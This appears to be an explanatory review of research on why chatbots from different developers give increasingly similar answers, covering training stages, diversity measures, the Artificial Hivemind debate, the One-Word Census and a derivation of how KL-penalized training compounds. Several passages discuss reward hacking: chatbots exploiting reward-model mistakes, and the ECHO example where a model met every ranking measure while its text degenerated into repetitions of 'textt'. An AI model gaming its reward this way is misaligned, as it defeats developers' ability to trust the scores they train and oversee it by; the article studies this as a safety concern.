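# Homogenization of style and views across chatbot generations and developers

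## How chatbots are trained, and what it means for them to converge

Chatbots from competing companies often give the same answer to questions that have many good answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models from more than twenty developers to name a tree in one word, up to eight times each, and 95 percent of the answers were "oak". When psychologists asked American undergraduates around 2004 to list trees, 31 percent put oak first. Longer texts show similar repetition. According to 404 Media and Gizmodo, Sil Hamilton and David Mimno of Cornell University generated 20,000 stories with several developers' models in 2026, and two-thirds of them included a lighthouse keeper called Elias.

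Researchers call the similarity among chatbots homogenization, or convergence. It covers stock words and phrasing, and perhaps opinions, and people disagree about what it means. Some think training is pulling the models away from the range of things people say. Others think the similarity is unsurprising because the companies use similar ingredients. Choosing between these views requires some knowledge of how developers make chatbots. It also requires being specific about how chatbots are alike, since they can be similar in some ways and different in others.

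### From text predictor to assistant

A language model takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). To write, the program draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model therefore has a distribution of possible answers to any prompt, and each reply is one sample from it. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each draw. At 1 the program uses them unchanged, and at 0 it always picks the most likely token.

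Training starts with pretraining, in which the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text. At each point, the developer compares the model's predicted odds for the next token with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly likelier. OLMo 3, an openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI, was pretrained on about 6 trillion tokens, according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026).

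Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular habit of answering questions. After "Name a tree." it may well go on with "Name a flower.", as a school worksheet would. It has also absorbed the habits of many writers, and the opening words determine which of those habits show. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, had base models produce random numbers after 100 different lead-ins, some playful and some stiffly formal. The probability of each number varied widely with the lead-in. For a single digit, one wording produced a clear peak at 7 and another strongly favored 1.

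In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer teaches the base model to answer requests by training it to imitate good example answers, using the same next-token method as before. Today other models often write these examples. For the version of OLMo 3 that reasons step by step before answering, the developers used about 2.3 million worked answers from just two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Imitation also makes other good answers less likely, because probabilities add up to one and raising the probability of the example answer lowers the probability of the rest.

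In preference optimization, human or AI judges compare answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model to predict which answers the judges prefer. The chatbot then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, raising the odds of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The two main versions of OLMo 3 were trained on roughly 200,000 and 260,000 such pairs.

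A reward model only approximates what people want, and a chatbot can learn to exploit its mistakes. Developers therefore often add a penalty that grows as the probabilities the chatbot assigns to its outputs move away from those of the model it started from. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, note that this penalty has attracted the most interest for tasks whose results can't be checked objectively, such as creative writing.

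Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the objective checks available in mathematics and code. The model attempts a problem many times, a program compares the final answer with the known one or runs the code, and training reinforces the attempts that passed. OLMo 3 used around 105,000 prompts at this stage, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The objective does not reward the model for keeping several correct ways to solve a problem. Mittal and colleagues point out that the model may end up putting all its probability on one top-scoring response.

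Commercial developers keep most of their training recipes private, but the broad outline is common to the field. Developers sometimes repeat stages or run them out of order. For example, the version of OLMo 3 that answers directly began supervised fine-tuning from the reasoning version, which had already been fine-tuned. DeepSeek made V3.2 by continuing to train an earlier release, without a new pretraining run, so the next round started from whatever the earlier training had done to the model's answers.

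### Repetition, similarity and distance from people

Within-model repetition means that one model gives similar answers when asked the same thing repeatedly, such as a chatbot that answers "oak" every time. If its competitors also answer "oak", that is between-model similarity. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) treats the two separately, as intra-model repetition and inter-model homogeneity. Neither compares models with people, which requires a human baseline (the spread of answers that people give to the same prompt) and a measure of how far the models are from it.

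Simple counts are useful for measuring how much one-word answers vary. The share of answers that match the most common one, called the modal answer, is a rough measure of concentration. Entropy reflects the whole distribution. It is zero when every answer is the same and grows as the answers become more varied and more evenly distributed. If the answers are four different trees, each equally common, the entropy is two bits. Entropy is easier to picture when converted into an "effective number" of answers, which is the number of equally common answers that would have the same entropy.

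While entropy describes a single distribution of answers, KL divergence compares two. To compute it from a model to people, we find how many times likelier each of the model's answers is to come from the model than from people, then average the logarithms of those ratios over the answers the model gives. In bits, each doubling of a ratio counts as one. The result is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it depends on the direction of the comparison. If people sometimes answer "maple" and the model never does, the divergence from people to the model is infinite, while the divergence from the model to people stays finite.

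An invented example shows how these quantities can move independently. Suppose that, when asked to name a tree, 40 percent of people say oak, 30 percent maple, 20 percent pine and 10 percent willow. Two people picked at random then name the same tree 30 percent of the time (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01), and the effective number of trees is about 3.6. Four model families from four companies might (a) all copy the human shares, (b) each settle on a different tree, or (c) all settle on the same tree.

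| Case | Two answers from one family match | Answers from two families match | KL divergence of each family from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) All copy the human shares | 30% | 30% | 0 bits |
| (b) Each settles on a different tree | 100% | 0% | 1.3 to 3.3 bits, depending on the tree |
| (c) All settle on oak | 100% | 100% | 1.3 bits |
| (c) All settle on willow | 100% | 100% | 3.3 bits |

The families are alike in (a) and (c), and far from people in (b) and (c). In (a), the four spreads of answers are identical. This likeness is easy to miss because individual answers match only 30 percent of the time, which is exactly the rate at which two people match. A match rate therefore means little without the human rate for comparison.

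In case (b), pooling the answers of all four families hides the fact that each family has collapsed onto one tree. Each tree gets 25 percent of the pooled answers, which makes them slightly more varied than the human answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two forests of fifty species, one with all fifty in every plot and the other with a single species in each plot. A survey of the whole forest gives the same result for both. The difference between (b) and (c) matters to users because switching to another company's chatbot gets them a different tree in (b) but changes nothing in (c).

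Real models fall between these cases. When *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) tested models in games that called for different answers, two copies of one model still gave the same answer 27 percent of the time, while two different models did so only 8 percent of the time.

Exact matches are too rare to be a useful measure for anything longer than a word, so most studies use embedding similarity instead. A separate model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) reports average similarities of 0.86 for two answers from one model, 0.75 for answers from two models and 0.66 for answers from two people. The fair comparison is between the last two figures. The first has no real human counterpart, because nobody can ask the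 same person a question fifty times with a fresh memory each time.

Even a fair comparison of this sort shows only which group's answers are more varied, not whether the two groups give the same answers. If the models in the example reversed the human shares, with willow at 40 percent and oak at 10, their entropy and match rate would equal the human figures exactly, even though they favored different trees. Something similar happens with countries. In Parikh's comparison, the models' answers were more varied than the American students' answers, but also very different from them. Sixty-six percent of the students named the United States, which came up only twice in 820 model answers. The rest of the model answers were spread over Japan, France, Canada and others.

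### Sharpening and displacement

The difference between the two rows for case (c) in the table matters for everything else. If all the models settle on oak, they have exaggerated a human habit. This is usually called sharpening, and it means that probability shifts toward answers that were already the most likely. A simple way to sharpen is to raise each share to a power above one and rescale so that the shares again add up to 100 percent. Squaring turns 40, 30, 20 and 10 into roughly 53, 30, 13 and 3. Higher powers push oak toward 100. Sharpening never changes the ranking, so it cannot make willow the most likely answer.

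If the models all settle on willow, that is displacement, a shift to answers that people rarely give. Unlike sharpening, which makes a model's answers less varied than the public's, displacement means the model has gained a preference from somewhere else.

Narrowing and displacement both seem to occur, even when models pick a random number. People asked for a digit choose 7 far more often than chance would predict, and so do most of the tuned models examined in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026). Those models also avoid multiples of ten almost completely, unlike their base models. For stories, *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) describes narrowing without much displacement, with the strongest models repeatedly writing something like the average human story.

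Ansari compares against base models rather than people, which is common because human answers are slow to collect and an open base model costs little to run. A base model is a decent but imperfect stand-in for the public. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that base models capture the variety of human speakers in a way that tuned assistants do not. But *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that OLMo's output was less varied than its training text, however the researchers sampled it. This gap can make the comparison with base models misleading. If a base model already favors some answer more than people do, later training may only sharpen the base model's distribution, and the final chatbot's answers will still be shifted relative to people's.

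The word "sharpening" is also used in a related dispute about models' abilities. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) discusses the hypothesis that reinforcement learning amplifies a few rewarded behaviors already present in the base model and suppresses the rest. Mittal and colleagues tested small models on mathematics and concluded that rewards for correct answers achieve more than sharpening alone can. Both disputes are about whether post-training selects from what the model learned in pretraining or adds to it.

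### The rival explanations, and why they matter

Several explanations for the convergence are in play, and they can be true together.

- Accumulated optimization: each round of training pushes a little toward whatever scores well, and the pushes add up as one model becomes the starting point for the next.
- Shared data: developers pretrain on much the same text, so the base models favor the same answers before anyone tunes them, which is roughly the position of Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*.
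- Shared preferences: judges everywhere like similar things, and in particular they tend to pick the more conventional of two equally correct answers, a habit that *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) calls typicality bias.
- Distillation: developers train their models on the outputs of other models, and the habits come along with the skills.

Skeptics argue that much of the measured similarity between chatbots' answers comes from how it is measured. Two sensible answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary no matter who writes them. Schaeffer and colleagues add that the image of time as a river, which chatbots often use, goes back to Heraclitus.

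The answer matters to a larger argument about AI safety. Judges' votes and reward models are imperfect stand-ins for what developers want, and a long-standing worry is that optimizing hard for an imperfect target eventually gives the highest scores to outputs that exploit its flaws. In one laboratory example, *ECHO* (2026), researchers trained the model Llama-2-7B to rank answers. It met every ranking measure, but almost all of its generated text degenerated into repetitions of "textt", a token to which the base model had assigned a very low probability.

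No company would release a chatbot that had drifted so far, but a milder drift spread over many rounds of training would be much harder to notice. One of the few signs visible from outside is a habit that is common among chatbots but rare among people. If such displacement were widespread, grew from one generation to the next, and couldn't be explained by the data or copying, it would suggest that real training optimizes strongly and in directions nobody chose. Plain sharpening is weaker evidence and harder to interpret. Chatbots might all say "oak" because they share data, with hardly any optimization, or because they were very strongly optimized toward judges who like familiar answers.

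## How alike the answers are, and the doubts about the measurements

Much of the argument about how alike chatbots are goes back to *Artificial Hivemind*, which covered more than 70 models. The researchers took about 26,000 requests with no single right answer from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. To check that the requests were open-ended, they had three human annotators judge each of 100 requests. A majority called the request open-ended in 89 percent of cases, and about a third of the individual judgments put the number of reasonable answers above twenty.

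The main measurement used 50 answers from each model to each of 100 such prompts, sampled at temperature 1, and averaged the embedding similarity over pairs of answers. For pairs from the same model, the average for a prompt was above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. For pairs from two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the models. Answers to unrelated prompts scored only 0.1 to 0.2.

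Answers were only slightly less similar when prompts left more room for variety. The average similarity was 0.80 for prompts where at least one annotator saw more than twenty possible answers, and 0.84 for the rest.

The researchers also pooled the answers of 25 models, 1,250 for each prompt, and picked the 50 that were most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. If every model had its own way of answering, they would all have come from one.

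The researchers' main example is a request for a metaphor about time. They plotted the answers from 25 models and saw two clusters. Answers in the larger one compared time to a river, and those in the smaller one compared it to a weaver.

*Artificial Hivemind* does not establish the cause, but it found that reward models' scores agreed noticeably less with people's ratings when the answers were about equally good. Twenty-five people rated each of the 750 answers. A chatbot trained on such reward-model scores might learn to favor one of several answers that people like equally.

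### What a similarity of 0.8 amounts to

Schaeffer and colleagues think the study's baseline, answers to unrelated prompts, is too low because those answers don't share a topic. They argue that a better baseline is pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as one metaphor of time as a river and another of time as a thief.

They built such pairs from the original data, which the original team had shared for 43 of the models. For 15 prompts, they had the model Claude Fable 5 read 100 answers each and assign every answer one core idea. For a larger set of 50 prompts, they grouped the answers by their embeddings with a clustering algorithm, and treated answers in different groups as different ideas. The median similarity of two answers with different ideas was 0.70 by Claude's labels and 0.72 by the clusters. Many such pairs scored higher still:

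| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, in the original study | 81% | 61% |
| Pairs from different clusters | 61% | 32% |
| Pairs with different ideas by Claude's labels | 54% | 20% |

(The original figures come from a run with min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety. The figures for ordinary sampling are at least as high.)

Two answers with a similarity score above 0.8 may therefore express different ideas, such as a river and a thief. But the original pairs still score above 0.8 between 1.9 and 3.1 times as often as the pairs with different ideas, and Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this remaining difference is real.

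The residual is harder to interpret. The floor comes from the models' own answers, so if all chatbots share a style, that style makes even answers with different ideas more similar. The floor would then be too high and hide some of the convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues found that style adds almost nothing to similarity when the topics differ, but they couldn't rule out that it adds something within a topic.

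The opposite problem is that any group of writers will sometimes hit on the same idea, and those pairs will score above a floor made only of different ideas. A group of people would therefore show a residual too. The comparison shows that models sometimes repeat each other's ideas, but human answers are needed to tell whether they do so more than people would.

Embedding similarity is also a rather poor guide to whether two answers share an idea. When one pair of answers shares an idea and another doesn't, the pair that does scores higher about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The floor also varied between prompts, from 0.33 to 0.81 by Claude's labels, so a threshold of 0.8 is demanding for some prompts and nearly meaningless for others.

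The finding about eight models has a similar weakness. If answers didn't differ by model, 50 drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight falls between 22 and one, the number that would indicate complete separation. Nobody has worked out what the number would be for 25 varied writers.

### Metaphors about time

The claim that the answers form two clusters holds up less well. Schaeffer and colleagues generated 750 metaphors about time with 15 mostly newer models and had Claude Fable 5 record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers. A weaver appeared in 13.6 percent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. The shares for these three come largely from a few models that offer several metaphors per answer. Among the 617 answers with only one metaphor, 85 percent used a river and 4 percent used a weaver.

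The original team's data look much the same. Of 2,150 answers from 43 models, 90 percent used the river, 4.5 percent used the thief, and 3.3 percent used weaving. The original plot drew on a slightly different set of models, so weaving may have been more common there.

The plot was probably misleading because it showed only two of the embeddings' many dimensions, and in the original team's data those two accounted for less than a fifth of the variation. Clustering methods that used more dimensions found between 4 and 44 groups in the same answers, and found just two groups only when their settings were deliberately coarse.

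The description of two clusters was wrong, but the answers were even less varied than it implied, because one metaphor appeared in nine out of ten of them. Among the single-metaphor answers from the 15 models, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86, slightly below the 2 that two equally common metaphors would give.

Time is also an extreme case. Schaeffer and colleagues tried eleven other topics, which they had chosen before collecting data. The most common idea accounted for 68 percent of the labeled answers about time, but only 23 percent of those about nature. Of the twelve topics, only change had more concentrated answers than time by this measure.

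The original team posted a revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* on October 6, 2026, soon after the critique. It keeps the similarity figures of 79 percent and 0.71 to 0.82 but softens the wording about the clusters, the baseline and the need for changes to training. It now calls weaving "a secondary" cluster, and it acknowledges that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify and that embeddings may not capture the full range of creative variation. Most of the numbers were never in dispute. Schaeffer and colleagues found an average within-model similarity of 0.805 in their own set of 15 models, which agrees with the original result and gives no sign that the problem is fixed in newer models.

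### Whether a different prompt helps

If the alternatives are still in the models, a user might be able to reach them by asking differently. But the original version of *Artificial Hivemind* concluded that better solutions had to come from training, because the sampling method min-p had left most of the similarity in place. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that human evaluations published by min-p's own developers show no gain in variety from it, so its failure is weak evidence against other methods. The original study had not tested any change to training either.

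They tested five rewordings of the metaphor prompt on all twelve topics and 15 models. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. Another told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. All five made the embeddings more spread out. By one measure, the combined answers from all models varied along about 120 dimensions with the poet prompt, compared with 44 with the plain prompt. Longer answers can't explain the change, because the prompt with the largest gain produced the shortest answers.

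The ideas changed less than the embeddings. Under the strongest rewordings, the share of the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the answers that Claude could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and the proportion of answers that Claude couldn't classify roughly doubled. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't assess whether the new metaphors were any good. Their experiment shows that a prompt can substantially change the measured variety, but it's less clear that users would get many more ideas.

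Parikh found a reason to doubt the measurements in a test of single-word answers. When asked to name a fruit, 44 models gave four different answers between them. When asked for an unusual fruit, they all avoided the usual answer and named twelve different fruits, but 44 percent of the answers were durian and 34 percent were rambutan.

### Similar points in different words

A single similarity score doesn't show which aspects of two texts are alike. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, used 25 measures covering meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style.

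Qiu and colleagues first checked the measures against human judgment. Eight annotators rated 90 pairs of answers, with three annotators for each pair. They rated overall similarity first, then rated similarity of meaning and of form in a separate round. Meaning affected the overall ratings most, but form also had an independent effect. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning. Matching the answers sentence by sentence with the same embedding model raised the correlation to 0.61. Embedding similarity's correlation with the ratings of form was only 0.14, too weak to distinguish from chance. In one example, two answers had an embedding similarity of 0.85, yet the annotators gave them 2 out of 5 overall, 3 for meaning and 1 for form.

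Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 prompts, with at least 30 answers from each model to each prompt. To put the 25 measures on a common scale, they computed three average distances for each one. The "within" distance is between two answers from the same model to the same prompt, and the "between" distance is between answers from two models to the same prompt. The "random" distance is between answers picked from the whole collection, regardless of model or prompt. The normalized score is

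N = (random − between) / (random − within)

A score of 1 means that two models' answers are as close to each other as two answers from one model. A score of 0 means that they are no closer than a random pair. For embedding similarity, expressed as a distance, the within figure is 0.101, the between figure 0.176 and the random figure 0.895:

N = (0.895 − 0.176) / (0.895 − 0.101) = 0.719 / 0.794 ≈ 0.91

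This was the highest score of the 25. Sentence-by-sentence matching scored about 0.8. Two standard measures of shared wording, ROUGE-L and BLEU, scored about 0.5 and 0.34. The lowest scores, around 0.1, were for stock openings and closings. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models make similar points in different words.

The 0.91 is somewhat suspect, for much the same reason as the original 0.8. Most random pairs answer different prompts, so a model gets most of the way up the scale just by staying on topic. Without the random pairs, the similarity looks less dramatic, since answers from two models are about 1.7 times as far apart as two answers from one model.

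The very low scores have the opposite problem. A chatbot's stock opening depends little on the question, so the openings in a random pair of answers differ about as much as those in any pair from two models. The score is therefore near zero almost automatically. Qiu and colleagues recommend using the scores only as a ranking and also looking at the raw distances.

The raw distances support the claim that models keep their own habits. The average mismatch in header use was 0.08 between answers from the same model and 0.40 between answers from different models. Whatever makes chatbots alike seems to affect content more than presentation. The study can't show whether their content is unusually alike, because people rated the answers but wrote none for comparison.

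### Counting answers instead of scoring them

A pilot for the One-Word Census gave Parikh reason to distrust embeddings. An embedding measure singled out ernie-4.5 as the model with the most unusual content, but its answers were just long and heavily formatted. When it had to answer in one word, it was in the more conventional half of the models. Qiu and colleagues, however, found that embedding scores barely reflect length and layout, so the fault may depend on the embedding model or the texts.

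The census avoids the problem by using answers so short that a program can check whether they are the same. It has 96 prompts. Ninety-five ask for a member of some category ("Name a tree. Reply with one word only."), and the other is "Pick a word." Each prompt starts a fresh conversation with no other instructions. The 105 models gave 78,348 usable answers in all. Parikh merged plurals and spelling variants before counting the answers.

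In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 percent of the answers. The desert was the Sahara 99 percent of the time, and the tool was a hammer 95 percent of the time. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58 percent. Answers varied more in categories with no obvious leading example, such as virtues, where honesty was the most common answer at only 23 percent. For "Pick a word", 46 percent of the answers were "serendipity", even though the word is rare in ordinary text.

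Because the one-word format may push a model toward the most obvious reply, Parikh repeated the questions without the length limit and recorded the first answer in each reply. Oak was just as dominant, but the format did matter for people's names. The most common painter changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh when the models could write freely. The 87 models from the larger developers were slightly more concentrated than the whole field, so small or eccentric models don't explain the concentration.

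Parikh also scores each model on how unexpected its answers are, given the answers of all the others. This is called answer-choice surprisal, and for a single answer it is

surprisal = −log₂ [ (times other models gave this answer + 1) / (all answers from other models + number of different answers) ]

The two additions keep the score finite when no other model gave the answer. Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers to the tree question, 790 of them "oak", and ten different trees came up in all. "Oak" then scores −log₂(791/842), which is 0.09 bits. A tree that no other model named scores −log₂(1/842), or 9.7 bits. Each additional bit means the answer is half as likely. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers.

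The scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small open model. A high score can reflect either a settled preference for less common answers or answers that vary from run to run. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs. Phi-4's answers varied much more widely, and its score dropped by two bits when Parikh requested temperature 0.

Default settings account for some of the conformity. The average score of 25 models rose from 1.54 to 2.10 bits when step-by-step reasoning was switched off, so their answers became less conventional.

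Even models that don't give the most common answer tend to agree on a substitute. Of the answers naming a condiment other than ketchup, 91 percent named mustard, and of those naming an inventor other than Edison, 95 percent named Tesla.

### Comparisons with people

Parikh took the human baseline from lists that undergraduates wrote around 2004. The students listed as many members of each category as they could, and Parikh counts the first item on each list as that student's answer. In 18 of the 20 categories that the lists share with the census, the models' most common answer had a larger share than the students' most common answer. The average share was 69 percent for the models and 36 percent for the students. The models rarely gave the students' second most common answers. For example, 14 percent of students listed an orange first among fruits, but only 3 of 828 model answers were oranges.

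Parikh worried that pooling eight answers from each model would mix repetition within a model with similarity between models, since each student gave only one answer. A second comparison therefore gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in each of the 14 categories for which the full spread of human answers is available. The leading answer took 75 percent of the models' votes and 34 percent of the students'. The effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students.

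That second comparison exaggerates the gap because it sets a single answer from each student against each model's most frequent answer. If every model copied the human shares exactly, with 40 percent for oak and 30 for maple, oak would still be the most frequent answer for all of them, and the effective number would be one. The pooled comparison, 69 against 36 percent, doesn't have this flaw and is safer to use.

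The votes are more useful for checking whether models have the same favorites as people. The models' top answer matched the students' in five of 14 categories. It would have matched in all 14 if the models had copied the students perfectly, or if they had only favored the students' most popular answers more strongly. Still, 92 percent of the models' votes went to an answer that at least one student had also given. That is an easy test to pass, but it shows that the models rarely vote for anything outlandish.

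However, the students are a narrow group, and listing everything that comes to mind is a different task from giving one word. A broader sample of people would probably give more varied answers, which would widen the gap in concentration, but it might also have different favorites.

Small changes in wording can also have large effects. Diamond made up 30 percent of the models' answers for "a gemstone" and 88 percent for "a precious stone". For the six categories whose wording differed from the norms, Parikh reran 44 of the models with the norms' exact wording. Categories with an obvious leading example are also overrepresented among the 20 shared ones, so the models' 69 percent is higher than is typical of the whole census.

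*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) gave models and 102 people recruited online the same three standard tests of creativity. One test is to list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a fork. Another is to write a chain of up to twenty associations from a starting word, and the third is to list ten words that are as unrelated as possible. The main comparison used seven models from seven developers. It compared the average embedding distance between different models' answers with the average between different people's answers, where a larger distance means more variety.

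| Test | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Chain of associations | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.67 | 0.82 |

Individually, the models were about as original as the people, scoring slightly higher on two of the tests and slightly lower on the chain of associations. As a group, they differed from the people because one model's original ideas were much the same as another's. Five models from Meta's Llama family were barely more alike than models from different companies.

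This design answers the main objection to *Artificial Hivemind*, because the people answered the same prompts, so sharing a topic would make their answers more alike too. But when Wenger and Kenett counted only one-word uses for objects, the distances rose to 0.71 for the models and 0.85 for the people. This halved the gap between them, which suggests that differences in phrasing accounted for part of it.

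Asking the models to be bold and original, and promising them a $200 reward, raised their distance on the same test from 0.46 to 0.58, still well below the human figure of 0.74. Asking them to be bland and unoriginal also raised it slightly.

Online participants may secretly use chatbots, which would make the human answers more alike and the gap look smaller. Wenger and Kenett compared their participants with people who had taken the tests in person before chatbots were common, and found broadly similar variety. A bigger limitation is that the study tested only seven models, all from 2024. It appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*.

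### What survives the criticism

The critics are right that a similarity score of 0.8 is not a threshold for convergence, and that similarity scores mean little without human answers to the same prompts. But where researchers have collected human answers, the models' answers have varied less. This was true in the creativity tests, the one-word categories and the multilingual study by Davey and colleagues. The tasks and the people differed in each case, and the census used no embeddings, so a single flaw in measurement is unlikely to explain all three results.

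The size of the gap is much less certain, especially for ordinary requests that call for a paragraph or more. Schaeffer and colleagues think the most valuable next step is to collect a matched set of human answers. They discarded a small pilot with three prompts because they suspected that most of the submissions came from chatbots.

The evidence that models give a narrower range of answers than people do is much stronger than the evidence that they give answers people wouldn't. The river of time and the oak, for example, are favorites among people too. The best sign so far that models favor different answers is that their top answer differed from the students' in nine of fourteen categories, but the students were a single group of American undergraduates from two decades ago.

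## The case for accumulated optimization

In the *Artificial Hivemind* data, nine in ten metaphors about time used a river, but few people can prefer rivers that strongly. If optimization accumulates, a slight preference could produce this result, because enough rounds of training would turn it into a near-certainty. The narrow range of chatbot answers would then reflect how much optimization has built up much more than how strongly anyone prefers the most common answers.

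People noticed that model outputs had become less varied before they agreed on a cause. They called this mode collapse, after the mode of a distribution, its most common value. On the page *mode collapse*, the writer Gwern complains that the outputs of tuned models "start to sound the same" and that raising the temperature no longer brings the variety back. The forum post *Mysteries of mode collapse* described "attractors", outputs that a model keeps returning to. Its author blamed RLHF for the habits of one OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, and later apologized for spreading a mistaken account of how OpenAI had trained it, but still thought it natural that reinforcement learning would reduce variety.

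Another forum post, *you are not immune to mode collapse*, argues that small shifts can compound across generations of models. Its example is an image generator whose training pictures are 70 percent dogs and 30 percent cats. The generator has limited capacity and spends more of it on dogs, so it draws them better. When it can't tell which animal belongs in a picture, a good dog is a safer choice than a mediocre cat, so its output has a higher share of dogs than the training pictures did. A second generator trained on that output produces an even higher share. In the post's words, "each successive step locks in the shift of the previous step". The post doesn't treat this as inevitable, and it accepts that developers can train on AI outputs without harm if they know what they are doing.

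*TPMM-DPO* (2026) makes a similar point about repeated rounds of DPO in chatbot training. The model from one round usually becomes the reference for the next, so any bias it picks up from noisy preferences passes into the next objective and may grow.

### From 60 percent to 97

The KL penalty introduced earlier makes it possible to calculate the compounding exactly. Let p(y) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y, ref(y) the probability under the reference model (the one that the penalty keeps it close to), and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximize

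average reward − β × KL(p‖ref)

where β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. Both terms are averages over the model's own answers, so they combine into one sum (with natural logarithms):

Σ p(y) × [r(y) − β log(p(y) / ref(y))] = −β Σ p(y) × log(p(y) / (ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)))

Now take ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) for every answer and divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to one. Call this new distribution p*. The sum becomes

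β log Z − β × KL(p‖p*)

Training can't change the first term. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and reaches zero only when p equals p*, so the best possible model is p* itself:

p*(y) = ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

For any two answers, Z cancels out, so the new odds are the old odds times exp(reward gap/β). If the developer repeats the training with p* as the reference, the odds go up by the same factor again, and after n rounds the total factor is exp(n × gap/β). Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, state the general result that K rounds, each starting from the result of the last, give exactly the same result as one round with a penalty of β/K, so six rounds are equivalent to one round with a sixth of the penalty.

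Suppose a chatbot compares time to a river in 60 percent of its answers and to a thief in the other 40 percent, and judges give the river answers a reward β/2 higher. The odds of river over thief start at 1.5 to 1, and each round multiplies them by exp(0.5), or about 1.65. The table shows how the river's share grows, along with two cases in which the judges slightly prefer a less common answer.

| Answer with the slightly higher reward | Start | 1 round | 3 rounds | 6 rounds | 12 rounds |
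|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The favorite (river) | 60% | 71% | 87% | 97% | 99.8% |
| The runner-up (thief) | 40% | 52% | 75% | 93% | 99.6% |
| A rarity | 1% | 2% | 4% | 17% | 80% |

Accumulated optimization can therefore exaggerate the existing ranking of answers, as a preference for the river does, or overturn it, as a preference for the thief does in the first round. If the preferred answer starts out rare, it stays uncommon for several rounds before it dominates.

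The penalty does little to stop this, because it covers only one round at a time. In the river example, no single round moves the model more than 0.04 bits from its reference, but after six rounds the model is 0.55 bits from where it began, about fourteen times the distance of the first round. If every round penalized distance from the original model, the best possible share for the river would stay at 71 percent no matter how many rounds were run. Starting each round from the latest weights therefore makes the odds compound only if the developer also updates the reference or drops the penalty, as the OLMo 3 team did for RLVR.

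The example also assumes that each round of training reaches its optimum and that β and the reward gap stay constant. According to the RLHF Book's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, the first team to use RLHF on language models kept adjusting β to hold the KL divergence near a target. The assumption about the reward gap matters more, because if judges tired of rivers, later rounds would undo the earlier ones. The view therefore depends on small preferences that keep the same direction from round to round.

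### Why common settings specify a single peak

Even one round of optimization can, in principle, greatly narrow the range of a model's outputs. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that, under common settings, training that worked perfectly would produce a model that puts nearly all its probability on a narrow set of outputs.

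One reason is that the relative likelihood of two answers grows exponentially with the gap between their rewards. With β at 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a gap of 0.1 between two answers that started out equally likely makes the better one more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, so the model will practically never give the other answer.

The second reason applies when rewards are equal, as in RLVR, where every correct answer typically scores 1. The exponential factor is then the same for every correct answer, so their relative odds stay as they were in the reference model. If one correct solution starts out 15 times as likely as another, it remains 15 times as likely at any value of β. The compounding in the river example therefore requires at least a small difference in reward.

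GX-Chen and colleagues also considered a case in which the less likely answer has the higher reward. The rewards were 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model gave the lower-reward answer nearly seven times as often. When the penalty weight β is above about 0.13, the best model still favors the lower-reward answer. Below that, it favors the higher-reward one. Weakening the penalty can thus change the result from a model that exaggerates the reference model's tendencies to one that favors a different answer.

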